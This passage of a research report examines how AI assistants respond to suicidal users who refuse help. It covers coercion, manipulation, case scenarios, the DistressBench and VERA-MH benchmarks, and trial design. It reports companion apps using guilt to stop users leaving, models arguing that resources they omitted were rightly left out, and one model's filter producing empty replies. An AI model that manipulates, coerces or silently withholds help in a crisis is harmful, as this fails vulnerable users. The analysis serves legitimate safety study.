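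These findings are about hospitals, and an assistant usually suggests something much milder. It can therefore recommend a crisis line or a friend more confidently than it could recommend a psychiatric ward. It should also believe a user who says a particular service made things worse.

The third premise is the least tested. Koko's one extra question about reluctance seems to have helped a little, but no trial has compared raising the subject once with raising it five times. The risk is that a person who feels pressed will stop confiding. *Does fear of coercion keep people away from mental health treatment?* surveyed 104 people with schizophrenia and related conditions, and 36% said that fear of forced treatment had been a barrier to seeking help. Past involuntary hospitalisation and recent warnings about what would happen if they didn't keep to their treatment independently predicted this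 fear. Such warnings are a form of pressing, though people who receive them may also have more to fear.

Persuasion by itself seems less risky. Researchers who reconstructed 171 admissions to two American psychiatric hospitals in the 1990s found that patients felt more coerced when other people had used threats, orders or force, but not when people had tried to persuade them.

The objection to the fourth premise is that a competent adult may decline help, even unwisely. Doctors generally consider adults competent to make a decision if they can understand the facts, see how the facts apply to them, weigh them up and state a choice. A suicidal person may well meet this test. But a user who refuses to ring a crisis line hasn't necessarily refused to discuss it, and a second mention is a small intrusion because the user can close the chat at any time. If the user says "stop bringing it up", they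 have refused the discussion as well, and the assistant needs a new reason to return to it, such as a sign that the danger has grown.

### What happens to trust after forced treatment

People who have been through forced treatment often say less about suicide afterwards. For *Investigating the impact of involuntary psychiatric hospitalization*, Jones, Gius and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been hospitalized involuntarily. Three quarters said the experience had damaged their trust, and some had become unwilling to disclose suicidal feelings. Some kept seeing a therapist but didn't mention those feelings. An assistant's makers could easily miss this effect, because a user who hides suicidal thoughts looks the same in the data as one who has recovered.

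The effect can also last. *Satisfaction and Perceived Coercion in Voluntary Hospitalisations* covers 140 patients who had chosen to enter hospital. The 53 who had experienced coercion before felt more coerced during the new stay and were less satisfied with parts of it, even after the researchers allowed for their state of health.

Bad treatment may do as much damage as compulsion. Psychiatric News Alert's *'Institutional Betrayal' During Psychiatric Hospitalization Leads to Patient Distrust* (2024) describes a survey of 814 former psychiatric inpatients, 62% of whom reported at least one kind of "institutional betrayal", such as staff who minimised their concerns. These patients were 30% more likely than the others to say they had become less willing to tell a professional about distressing thoughts, and 45% more likely to say the same about entering hospital voluntarily. Patients who were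 already distrustful may also remember their stay more harshly.

There is also evidence on the other side. Aftab, LaGrotta and colleagues surveyed 62 patients in the Cleveland area for *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* (2019). After a hospital stay, 36% were less likely to tell their psychiatric provider about thoughts of harming themselves, but another 36% were more likely to. Patients whom the police had brought in were more likely than the others to say they would disclose more. But the police had brought in only 17 patients, 82% of the whole sample had agreed to their admission, and most were on good terms with their provider. By contrast, *The Influence of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Mental Health Help-Seeking*, a study of LGBTQ people of colour, found that those who had encountered police on the way to hospital had weaker intentions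 to seek help in future.

Many involuntary psychiatric patients later approve of their admission or treatment. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* followed involuntary patients in ten European countries. Of the 1,353 interviewed after three months, 62.6% thought their admission had been right. The share was 57.7% among those who had received forced medication and 64.6% among the others. A review cited in *Coercion in psychiatric care* found that between 33% and 81% of patients later considered their admission justified or their treatment beneficial.

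Psychiatrists sometimes call this the "thank you" test. Its obvious weakness is that about a third of the European patients did not take part in the three-month interview, and the most bitter may have been among them. A patient can also think the hospital was right and still resolve never to mention suicide again. Forced treatment clearly doesn't destroy trust in everyone, but it does so often enough that an assistant should count lost disclosure among the harms of any threat of force, even an implied one.

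### Information, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Information* means true statements that bear on the person's choice, including ones that might put them off accepting help. *Persuasion* means giving reasons that the person can examine and reject. Both leave the decision with the person.

*Manipulation* is harder to define. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) groups most definitions into three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. Its examples include exaggerating the advantages of a choice, making someone feel guilty, heightening a fear and nagging. For an assistant, a workable definition is influence that relies on a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to the facts, or wearing the person down.

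*Coercion* uses a threat. Bioethics Today's *Context Matters* describes a framework in which a threat leaves a person who refuses worse off than before, while an offer does not. Hempeler and colleagues object that this ignores the power professionals have over patients. They argue that a proposal is coercive if the patient has good reason to believe that refusing will make them worse off, whether or not it would. Their version suits an assistant better, because users rarely know what the company behind it can do.

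The table sorts some invented sentences.

| What the assistant writes | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Crisis counsellors rarely send anyone without consent, but they can." | Information | It is true and includes the unwelcome part |
| "You said talking to your sister helps you sleep. I think you should text her." | Persuasion | The user can check the reason and reject it |
| "They will never send the police." | Manipulation | The promise is false and works only if the user believes it |
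| "You have one hour to call before it's too late." | Manipulation | The assistant has invented the deadline |
| "Think what you're doing to your mother." | Manipulation | It uses guilt to make refusing unbearable |
| "I'll talk to you again once you've called." | Coercion | Refusing costs the user support they already had |

If an assistant falsely promised that the police would not come, some of the many people it talks to would find them at the door, and would have reason to distrust both the assistant and the crisis line. Some people would still defend the promise if it saved a life. That would be paternalism, like a doctor's comforting lie, a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A true account of what a service may do could also help people speak when uncertainty about the rules keeps them quiet. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a student at a university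 outside their home state held back from a counsellor partly because they did not know the local reporting laws.

Inventing urgency is wrong for similar reasons, but telling a user about real urgency informs them. If a user has already taken steps to end their life, the assistant can truthfully say, "This is an emergency."

Using guilt to press a person is particularly risky. Most of the AI users in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues turned to AI partly to avoid burdening others, and reminding such users of the pain they are causing could confirm their belief that they are a burden. The assistant can still ask who matters to the user, as long as it lets the user say why.

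Withholding support until the user accepts human help is the clearest case of coercion, assuming the user could otherwise have kept talking. The Mental Elf's article on pressure in psychiatry, *"Necessary evil" or hidden harm?*, counts making access to services conditional as informal coercion. Withholding support would also leave the user alone at the worst time, and Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a conversation in a crisis may itself be harmful.

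A friend who says "If this gets worse, you could end up in hospital" is making an honest prediction. But *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of interview studies, notes that patients can hear predictions and even advice as threats when they come from someone with the power to act on them. If an assistant's maker can alert anybody, the assistant should explain when that happens before it asks questions that might trigger an alert.

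Asking "Would you consider texting the crisis line?" once is persuasion at most, but asking a sixth time is nagging, even though the question is honest. A reasonable rule is to raise a refused service again only when something has changed, for example if the danger has grown, the user has given a new reason for refusing, or the assistant has a different kind of help to suggest.

### The opposite failure

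An assistant that respects every refusal can still do harm if it becomes the only one the person talks to. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, about one in six people already used AI as their only support. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that the same share showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. These estimates don't show how many people are in both groups.

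The best-known study of dependence, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), is a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Its 981 participants used ChatGPT every day. At the end, those who had used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The trial randomised the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation but not how long people chatted, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. It did not study people in crisis, and nobody seems to have measured whether a supportive assistant makes suicidal users less likely to seek human care.

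Some products discourage people from leaving. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* cites work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) on how popular companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, respond when users say goodbye. More than a third of the replies used a tactic such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments, these replies kept people chatting for longer, but more out of curiosity and anger than enjoyment. An assistant might use some of the same tactics to push a user towards a crisis line, and they would still be dishonest despite the better aim.

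An assistant that stays with a reluctant user should therefore make it easy to leave. It can say what it cannot do, such as sit with them or notice tomorrow that they haven't got up. If the user mentions a friend, it can ask about the friend. When they say they are going to ring someone, it should say goodbye and let them go. A person with nobody else to talk to at three in the morning may reasonably rely on an assistant for the rest of the night. If that reliance continues for weeks and they drop people they used to talk to, it becomes worrying, and the assistant should say so.

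### An adult once held against their will

No trial has tested the answers in this case and the next three, so they are inferred from the evidence. "Acting without consent" means the company, or a service it works with, alerts somebody. In early 2026, big AI companies generally did not send the police, so for many products the question is what the company should build.

The suicidal woman in the worked conversation had once spent nine days in hospital. Suppose the hospital held her against her will, and she now says she will never speak to a professional again. The assistant should begin much as it did in that conversation, by reflecting back what she has said and asking whether she is thinking of killing herself tonight.

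If she says no, the assistant can tell her accurately how crisis lines use the police and ask whether that changes anything. After a second refusal, it should stop suggesting crisis lines and offer help that she controls. They could write a safety plan together, or choose a friend who would come over if things got worse. She could also gain some say over what she fears by writing down what she would want in an emergency, including which hospital she would least object to.

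Neither suicidal thoughts nor her refusal to call would justify acting without her consent. Lundahl (2024), in *Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure*, argues that the benefits of compulsory admission usually don't justify its harms when its main purpose is to prevent suicide. Others reply that hospitalised patients die more often because they were more ill to begin with. No controlled trial can settle this, but the Pittsburgh and veterans studies both suggest caution with borderline patients. But if she is attempting suicide, or says she is about to, and refuses every lesser step, sending help is justified because she may soon be unable to change her mind.

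### A person whose delusion includes psychiatrists

Suppose a man writes that psychiatrists have put a transmitter in his teeth and are reading his thoughts. Referring him to a psychiatrist would make the assistant seem to him like part of the plot. Agreeing with him would strengthen a belief that may put him in danger, and arguing would probably end the conversation. The assistant could begin with what he does recognise, such as his fear: "That sounds terrifying. When did you last sleep?" It should soon ask whether he feels safe, whether he has thought of hurting himself or anybody else, and whether voices are telling him to do anything.

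If he asks whether the assistant believes him, it should answer truthfully. It can say that it doesn't think anyone is reading his thoughts, but that his fear is real and he shouldn't have to face it alone.

After a second refusal, the assistant can suggest a relative who could stay the night or a family doctor who could help with the sleeplessness. It must not pretend that the doctor will only discuss sleep. If the person discovered the trick, he would have real evidence that people were conspiring to get him treated.

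The case for treatment without consent is stronger here than for the woman, because he may be unable to weigh the decision. Lundahl makes an exception for conditions such as acute psychosis, which hospitals can often treat effectively and which are likely to leave patients without this ability. *Beyond risk* also says that hospitalisation remains useful in some acute psychotic episodes. But an assistant can't diagnose psychosis from a chat, and a strange belief is not an emergency. Before acting, the assistant would also need signs of serious danger, such as a plan to attack one of the psychiatrists, voices ordering him to kill himself, or several days without drinking because he thinks the water is poisoned. Even then, he may not be grateful, since patients with schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder in the ten-country study were less likely than others to approve of their admission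 afterwards.

### A teenager afraid of their parents

A 15-year-old says they want to die and begs the assistant not to tell their parents. Young people often hide suicidal thoughts even from professionals. In *Non-disclosing youth*, 39% of young people who had suicidal thoughts and a mental health professional had not told that professional about the thoughts.

The assistant should ask about immediate danger, then ask, "What do you think would happen if they found out?" The answer helps distinguish a parent who might be upset from one who might be violent. If the teenager expects tears or a lecture, the assistant can help them plan a first sentence or suggest having another adult in the room. Some of the young people whom Jones and colleagues interviewed had more support from their families after their hospital stay, so parents may react better than their children fear. If the teenager fears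 a beating, the assistant should stop suggesting the parents.

After a teenager refuses a second time, the assistant can offer a choice of other adults, such as an aunt, a school nurse or a counsellor on a text line. It should explain that some of them may have to pass on what they hear, particularly about abuse or immediate danger. The teenager may then say less, but is also less likely to feel betrayed if the adult does pass something on.

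The threshold for acting without consent is lower for a minor. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment* limits its case for user choice to adults and older adolescents, and calls for stricter safeguards for younger children. A specific plan to attempt suicide soon would justify acting without consent, as would serious continuing abuse. But an automatic alert to a parent could reach the person the child fears. When the child has described violence at home, a person should review the case before any alert is sent, and the alert should go to emergency or child protection services rather than to a parent.

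### Signs of a heart attack in someone who distrusts hospitals

A 58-year-old man has had crushing pressure in his chest for 20 minutes. It has spread to his left arm, and he is sweating. He says hospitals killed his brother and he won't go to one.

The assistant should press him immediately: "This could be a heart attack. Please call an ambulance now, and unlock the front door." Most chest pain has some other cause, but he needs tests to find out, and heart muscle can die while he waits. The danger may be immediate, the treatment is known to work, and a delay of minutes can matter. The case for pressing him is therefore much stronger than the case for pressing someone to ring a crisis line, and the assistant can be blunter. It should wait to discuss his brother's death until he has called.

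If the user refuses a second time to go to hospital, the assistant should keep pressing but suggest a smaller step. It can tell him that paramedics can examine him at home, and that he can generally still refuse to go with them. It can also suggest that he could put the emergency operator on speaker or call a neighbour to sit with him. The assistant can ask what he fears most about the hospital, but should keep the question to one sentence. It shouldn't say that the paramedics will "just have a quick look", because they will probably urge him to go.

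If he understands that he might die and still refuses, that is his decision, and an unwise decision does not show that he is incompetent to make it. The company would be justified in sending an ambulance if he became confused, or if he stopped replying after describing these symptoms. Sending an ambulance to someone who has only closed the app is a much smaller mistake than leaving him unconscious on the floor. The company would need his location to send one, so the assistant should ask for his address early and tell him why.

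## Measuring whether the person reached help

Nobody knows whether the replies suggested for those four people would bring any of them closer to help. To find out, researchers would have to follow real users after the chat ends, which they have barely begun to do. In *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) searched six databases up to December 2025 and found 29 papers on how generative AI chatbots respond when people disclose a risk of suicide or self-harm. Twenty of the papers only audited the chatbots' replies. Kelly and colleagues call for research on how the replies affect people's health, with follow-up in real-world or clinical settings.

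### The chain of events

Six events matter between a referral and a recovery. The assistant offers help, and the user accepts the offer, tries to make contact, reaches a human, keeps in touch for as long as they need to, and is better off afterwards. Each event loses some people, so the share who reach a human is a product:

share who reach help = share offered help × share of those who accept × share of those who try × share of those who get through

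Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant offers help to 90% of users in crisis, 40% of those accept, half of those try to make contact, and 80% of those get through. Then 14.4% of users in crisis reach a human. Offering help to all of them would raise that figure only to 16%, while persuading 60% to accept would raise it to 21.6%. Companies whose assistants already offer help to nearly everyone in crisis therefore have little to gain from offering it more often.

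People don't always follow the steps in order. Many of the Koko users who doubted they would use a crisis service later said they had tried one, and plenty of people call a friend without a referral. Counting contacts directly is safer than multiplying estimates for each step.

Compliance measures score only what the assistant did, while an *outcome measure* scores what happened to the person. The table shows how far along the chain some existing measures go.

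| Measure | What it counts | Last event it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Referral notices that a company issued | Offered |
| DistressBench | Criteria that a reply to a scripted user meets | Offered |
| VERA-MH | Safe and unsafe replies to a simulated user | Offered |
| Koko's question about likelihood | What users say they will do | Accepted |
| Follow-up questions from Koko and ResourceBot | What users say they did | Attempted |
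| Quitline records in the Houston trials | Smokers who enrolled in treatment | Reached |
| Safety plan study at veterans' hospitals | Suicidal behaviour over six months | Better off |

Only the compliance measures in the first three rows apply to today's general assistants. No trial seems to have used any of the later measures with suicidal users of these assistants.

### DistressBench

The most detailed compliance measure is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. *DistressBench* tested 25 models on 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all of the other 419.

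Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 criteria, such as giving the number of the 988 line. A clinician gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance in that conversation. A language model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. Three language models then judge whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides. The score for one conversation is

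S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. If a reply meets criteria with weights of 18 and 12 but misses one with a weight of 10, it scores 30 out of 40, or 75%. Each model goes through every conversation three times, and its overall score is the average.

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Answers the clinicians prepared with the criteria in front of them scored 98.7%. Models did best at avoiding harm. The median model met 98.2% of the criteria on not moralising and 94.5% of those on harmless content, but 70.3% of those on resources and 46.0% of those on steps to reduce distress.

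Rein and colleagues also looked at what models did after recognising a crisis. In 35.3% of the 36,337 scored conversations where a model met every criterion for recognition, it missed at least one specified resource action. Even the best model missed at least one such action in 15.9% of the crises it recognised.

Roughly a third of recognised crises had a missed action, but most of these users were still offered some route to human help. The researchers read a random 200 of the conversations with a missed action and found such a route in 94.5% of them. Typically the model had given general advice where the clinician wanted a specific service or safety step. The other 5.5% offered no route, which works out at about 2% of all recognised crises. However, 8.0% of the 200 offered nothing adequate to the danger the user had expressed.

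Some of the missed actions might be good practice with a reluctant user. DistressBench scores only the last reply, so a model that gives the crisis line in its first reply and doesn't repeat it can lose points. In 21% of the sampled conversations with several turns, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. Rein and colleagues do not report how many of those users had turned the offer down, but if one had, asking a question may have been wiser than giving the number again. The researchers chose to score only the last reply because a user experiences the reply they actually receive. Scores that gave credit for earlier replies matched clinicians' ratings less closely, but the clinicians had been told to grade the last reply, so this doesn't settle which rule is better.

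The models' choices often conflicted with the criteria. Rein and colleagues showed 22 models one of their own replies that had failed a criterion alongside a clinician's reply that met it, without naming the criterion, and asked which was the better message to send. The models mostly chose their own. When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of their explanations included an argument that leaving it out was right. The models may have been wrong, but settling what helps people requires finding out what users did next, which more ratings of replies can't show.

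A higher score also doesn't clearly mean a better reply. The clinicians who checked the judges also marked whether they would send each reply. Replies a clinician would send met 66.5% of the criteria by that clinician's count, and those they wouldn't send met 58.2%. The gap is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send. Longer replies also tend to score higher, since they have more room to meet criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and fell to seventh place when the researchers adjusted for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan takes space, but someone who has just refused help may not read 747 words.

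DistressBench's main limitation for users who refuse help is that the clinicians wrote the user's messages in advance. If the script has the user write "I'm not calling anyone" in the third message, every model receives that message, whatever its first two replies were. This makes comparisons between models fair, and the researchers checked on a sample that the scripted messages still made sense after different replies. But the user can't change their mind, get angry or leave, so the benchmark can't show whether a reply changed a refusal.

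DistressBench is still a better test than one that counts refusals as safe, because it scores an empty reply as zero instead of as a success. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because of a filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user's agitation escalated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned an empty final reply in 1.7% of attempts.

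### VERA-MH

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) has a language model play the user and respond to the chatbot, based on one of 100 profiles that clinicians checked. The profiles vary in suicide risk, readiness to disclose, isolation and access to care. A tenth of them have no suicide risk, to identify chatbots that raise false alarms. The researchers, from the mental health company Spring Health, recommend two conversations per profile, each with up to 30 turns.

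A second language model then judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. It rates how well the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, supported the user, and stayed within the limits of what AI should do. Each behavior is rated as best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

To get VERA-MH's top rating on human care, a chatbot must give specific crisis resources, encourage professional care and human connection, offer ways of coping, and address whatever keeps the user from seeking help. The last requirement, barrier reduction, makes VERA-MH more useful than DistressBench for judging how an assistant handles reluctance. But VERA-MH rates whether the chatbot addressed the barrier, not whether the user then contacted anyone for help.

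Belli and colleagues also told the simulated users to end the conversation if they felt they would get nothing more from it, and many left in apparent frustration. These exits could become a useful early warning about replies that drive people away, but the ratings don't count them. Before using them this way, somebody would have to check whether real users leave at the same points.

VERA-MH evaluates only the chatbot's text, not pop-ups or intervention by a human. Its scores would therefore not reflect some of the most promising handoffs, such as Claude's crisis banner, ChatGPT's Trusted Contact or a telephone call from Therabot's staff. Belli and colleagues also state that the test measures safety, not effectiveness.

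*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version's ratings with clinicians' ratings. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three rating each conversation. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

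The six clinicians disagreed most on guiding users to human care, where their ratings differed 34% of the time. Across all five areas, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rubric, so outsiders would probably agree less.

The simulated users were only moderately convincing. The clinicians typically rated their overall presentation mostly realistic and their writing style somewhat realistic, and complained of repetition. Users meant to be guarded or open about their suicidal thoughts came across as intended in only 36.5% of ratings. This is a serious weakness for studying reluctance, because guarded users are hard to imitate. The team has since tried to reduce the repetition and expanded the original ten profiles to 100. Bentley and colleagues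 list refusal to engage with resources among the patterns that future versions need to cover, and acknowledge that nobody knows whether the results apply to real users.

### What California will count

From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) will require companies that run companion chatbots to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data. The reports may contain only this information and nothing that identifies users.

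The count of notices has no denominator. A company could report a million because it has many users, detects distress well, raises false alarms or repeatedly shows the same person the same helpline number. The chatbot that kept telling R52 to call a helpline would add to its maker's total each time. A company whose assistant stopped repeating itself would report fewer notices, and a journalist comparing the figures might conclude that the company had become less careful.

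An earlier draft would have revealed slightly more by requiring companies to report how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to undergo regular outside audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The first figure would have allowed a rough estimate of the share of disclosures that led to a referral. The law on minors and chatbots that Lecher describes will still require audits. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the attorney general will publish a yearly report on them from 2028.

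SB 243 does not stop a company from publishing better figures elsewhere, such as how many users received a notice, how many received more than one, and how many opened a link to a crisis service. These figures still would not show that anyone spoke to a counsellor.

### Two invented assistants

Suppose two assistants each talk to 1,000 users in crisis. Assistant A almost always gives a referral. Assistant B gives fewer referrals but spends more time finding out what each user would accept.

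| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users referred | 980 (98%) | 800 (80%) |
| Share of referred users who make contact | 10% | 20% |
| Users who make contact | 98 | 160 |

Assistant A would score 18 percentage points higher than B on a compliance measure. If each referral produced one notice, A's maker would report 980 notices to California and B's maker would report 800. But 62 more people reached a human through B than through A. Even if A had referred its last 20 users and all of them had made contact, B would still be ahead by 42 people.

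B's better average doesn't make it safe. Someone needs to review the 200 users it didn't refer. B may have been right not to refer users who only mentioned a suicidal thought from years ago, but it should have referred anyone who was planning to kill themselves that night. Compliance measures are good at finding such failures before a company releases a model, when there are no outcomes to count yet.

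The example also assumes the two assistants have similar users. If B's users were more willing to seek help from the start, its replies may have contributed nothing. Comparing real products has the same weakness as comparing the clinics that used warm handoffs with those that didn't, and random assignment solves it in both cases.

### A trial of two ways to reply

A trial could begin when a user who has written about suicide declines to contact the crisis line the assistant has suggested. Software would then randomly assign the user to one of two response styles. In one, the assistant would respond with sympathy and recommend the line again. In the other, it would ask once what puts the user off, answer briefly, and offer a choice between texting a crisis service and contacting someone they know. Both groups would already have the crisis line's number, so the trial wouldn't withhold it from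 anyone. The trial would exclude anyone in immediate danger, and the assistant would give them its normal emergency response.

Each user should keep the same style in later conversations, or somebody who comes back the next night could get both styles. The researchers should also analyse everyone they assigned, including people who closed the chat before reading the reply. Including only users who answered the assistant's question would favour the more willing ones.

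Asking for consent is difficult because a suicidal person who has just refused one request is in a poor position to consider another. A company could invite users to join the research when they set up their accounts, though those who agree may be less wary of services than those who don't. Alternatively, an ethics board might waive individual consent for a study comparing two replies that assistants already give, but it would have to be satisfied that the risk was minimal, and it might not be.

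A few days later, the assistant could ask, "Have you talked to anyone about what was going on?" The possible answers should include friends, relatives and doctors as well as crisis lines. A trial that counted only helplines would have recorded none of the 53 people whom Ajmani and colleagues studied as reaching help, although many of them turned to a friend, a relative or a professional.

People may also say they reached help when they didn't, to please the assistant or to end the questions. A *referral code* offers a way to check without relying on their honesty. The two groups could each receive a different link or word to text, and the crisis service would count how many conversations began with each. This wouldn't require the service to identify anyone or the company to know what they talked about.

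With a shared code, researchers can't tell one person who texts five times from five people who text once. Codes also miss users who call from memory or turn to a friend instead. If one style persuades people to text a sister, that style would look worse if researchers used only the codes. The best design would use the codes to measure contact with crisis services and the question to measure all human help.

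Removing names is not enough to protect users' privacy. A violent partner, or a parent who doesn't know the user is seeking help, could see a notification such as "Did you call the crisis line?" on the user's locked phone. The notification should mention only a new message, and users should be able to turn off follow-up. The company should store the answers separately from the chats, delete them after the analysis, and publish only totals.

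### Silence and departure

Many users won't answer the question. They may be better, embarrassed, in hospital or dead, or they may have deleted the app because the assistant annoyed them. On Koko, only 41% answered when asked after five hours, and fewer would probably answer after a longer delay.

A larger trial would not solve this. Suppose that 41% of each group answer, and that 12% of those in the first group report contact with a human, compared with 10% in the second. If the rate among people who didn't answer is 1.4 percentage points higher in the second group, the true difference between the groups is zero. The researchers should decide in advance how to treat missing answers, and report the result under several assumptions. They could also pick a random sample of the people who didn't answer and try much harder to reach them, perhaps by another channel or with a small payment. They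 would learn more about the people who didn't answer from a few hundred such replies than from adding thousands of users who also don't answer.

Counting only the users who answer a follow-up question can make the less effective style look better. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 users to a pushy style and 1,000 to a gentler one, and those who leave neither seek help nor answer the question. The pushy style drives away 300 people, and 12% of the remaining 700 contact human help, which is 84 people. The gentler style drives away 50, and 10% of the remaining 950 contact human help, which is 95 people. The pushy style has the higher contact rate among those who answer (12% versus 10%) but the lower rate among everyone assigned (8.4% versus 9.5%).

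Researchers should count how many people leave soon after the reply and how many don't return within a month. Neither figure is a sign of failure by itself, since someone may close the chat to ring a friend. The figures are worrying if one style of reply leads more people to leave without leading more of them to contact human help. To find out whether people who return have stopped confiding in the assistant, researchers could ask them at follow-up whether they would tell it if the thoughts came back.

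### How many people a trial needs

Trials of small changes in wording need many participants. The usual approximation for comparing two percentages is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares who make contact. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

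To detect a rise from 10% to 12%, a trial needs about 3,800 people in each group. If only 41% answer the follow-up question, the trial has to enrol about 9,300 in each group to get that many answers. Detecting the larger gap between the two invented assistants, 9.8% against 16%, would take only about 455 people in each group if every outcome were known.

A small company may be unable to recruit 18,600 participants. Koko had to enrol 39,450 new users to find 1,580 in crisis. By contrast, about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them refused a referral and joined the trial, it would be full in less than two weeks. The main challenges for OpenAI would be obtaining consent, protecting privacy and being willing to publish a disappointing result.

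### Why most trials can't count deaths

A referral is meant to keep people alive and make their lives more bearable, so ideally a trial would count suicides and attempts. But the rarer an event is, the more people a trial needs. The table uses invented rates and assumes the better style changes each by a fifth, as in the example of 10% and 12%.

| Outcome | Rate with the usual style | Rate with the better style | People needed in each group |
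|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with a human | 10% | 12% | 3,800 |
| Suicide attempt within a year | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Death by suicide within a year | 0.1% | 0.08% | 350,000 |

These figures assume that the researchers learn what happened to everyone. Deaths can't be counted by messaging users, so the company would have to match users to official records, which requires their real names. Many people discuss this subject with an assistant because they can stay anonymous. Attempts are almost as hard to count, since some never lead to hospital treatment and people may not want to report them. A one-fifth reduction is also optimistic for a change in a single reply.

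Researchers should still record every death and serious emergency they learn about during a trial. Independent monitors could then stop the trial if one style appeared dangerous, even though there would be too few events to prove a benefit.

### When an early sign can stand in for the outcome

Most trials will therefore need a *surrogate outcome*, an early measure that stands in for what happens to people later and should predict it. A stated intention to seek help is a weak surrogate, since Koko's users often did the opposite of what they had predicted. Contact that a service confirms is closer to the real outcome and harder to fake.

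Raising the surrogate also has to improve the outcome. Contact could predict the outcome only because people who make contact differ from those who don't. In the trial with hospitalised smokers in Kansas, higher enrolment didn't lead more people to stop smoking. Contact with a crisis line could likewise rise without more people getting help, because people tap a link, wait in a queue and give up.

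The surrogate can also miss harm. For example, a false promise about the police could bring more calls tonight but reduce trust later. It can miss benefits too. A trial that counted only appointments might have missed any benefit from Motto and Bostrom's letters, which didn't ask anyone to make an appointment.

Doupnik's pooled studies provide the best support for using contact as a surrogate. In them, brief interventions raised attendance at follow-up care and reduced suicide attempts. But those interventions often included safety plans, which may have prevented attempts even without the follow-up care. A stronger test would need several trials that measure both contact and later suicidal thoughts. If the reply styles that produced the largest rises in contact also produced the largest falls in suicidal thoughts, researchers could rely on contact with more confidence.

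Until those trials exist, researchers testing an assistant should use confirmed contact as the main outcome. About two weeks later, they should also ask people whether they still have suicidal thoughts and whether the human they reached helped. If one style sends more people to a crisis line but more of them say afterward that they would never call again, the extra contacts shouldn't count as a success.

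## Training a model to hand people over

If a company can measure whether users reach a human, it can in principle train its assistant to make this happen more often. So far, companies have mostly trained on opinions about the assistant's replies, which are easier to collect.

### Rules and example conversations

Training usually starts with written rules for what makes a reply good or bad. Clinicians then write ideal replies to sample messages, and the developer adjusts the model until it is likely to produce similar ones. Clinicians also rate the model's replies to check whether it has learned the rules.

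In October 2025, OpenAI reported results for a GPT-5 update it had developed with help from more than 170 clinicians. On an automated test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model followed OpenAI's rules 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians also compared its replies with those of GPT-4o, an older model, and found 52% fewer undesirable ones. OpenAI had picked test conversations that models tend to get wrong, so the failure rate in everyday use should be much lower than 9%.

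The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Two people who each labelled a random half of the replies desirable would agree 50% of the time. So the model learned a standard that experts would dispute in roughly one case in four. The scores also don't measure whether users accepted the help. In one of the sample conversations OpenAI published, ChatGPT asks a frightened user whether they would "feel okay talking to" a professional, a friend or a doctor, mentions 988 and asks another question. This is a reasonable first referral, but neither sample shows a user turning one down.

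OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training on warning signs that build up slowly. In rare high-risk cases, a separate model writes a short summary of what the user has said, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. The rate of safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm rose by 50%. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the rise could be from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. Such a summary could also record which services a user has refused and why, so that the assistant does not suggest them again, though OpenAI does not mention this use.

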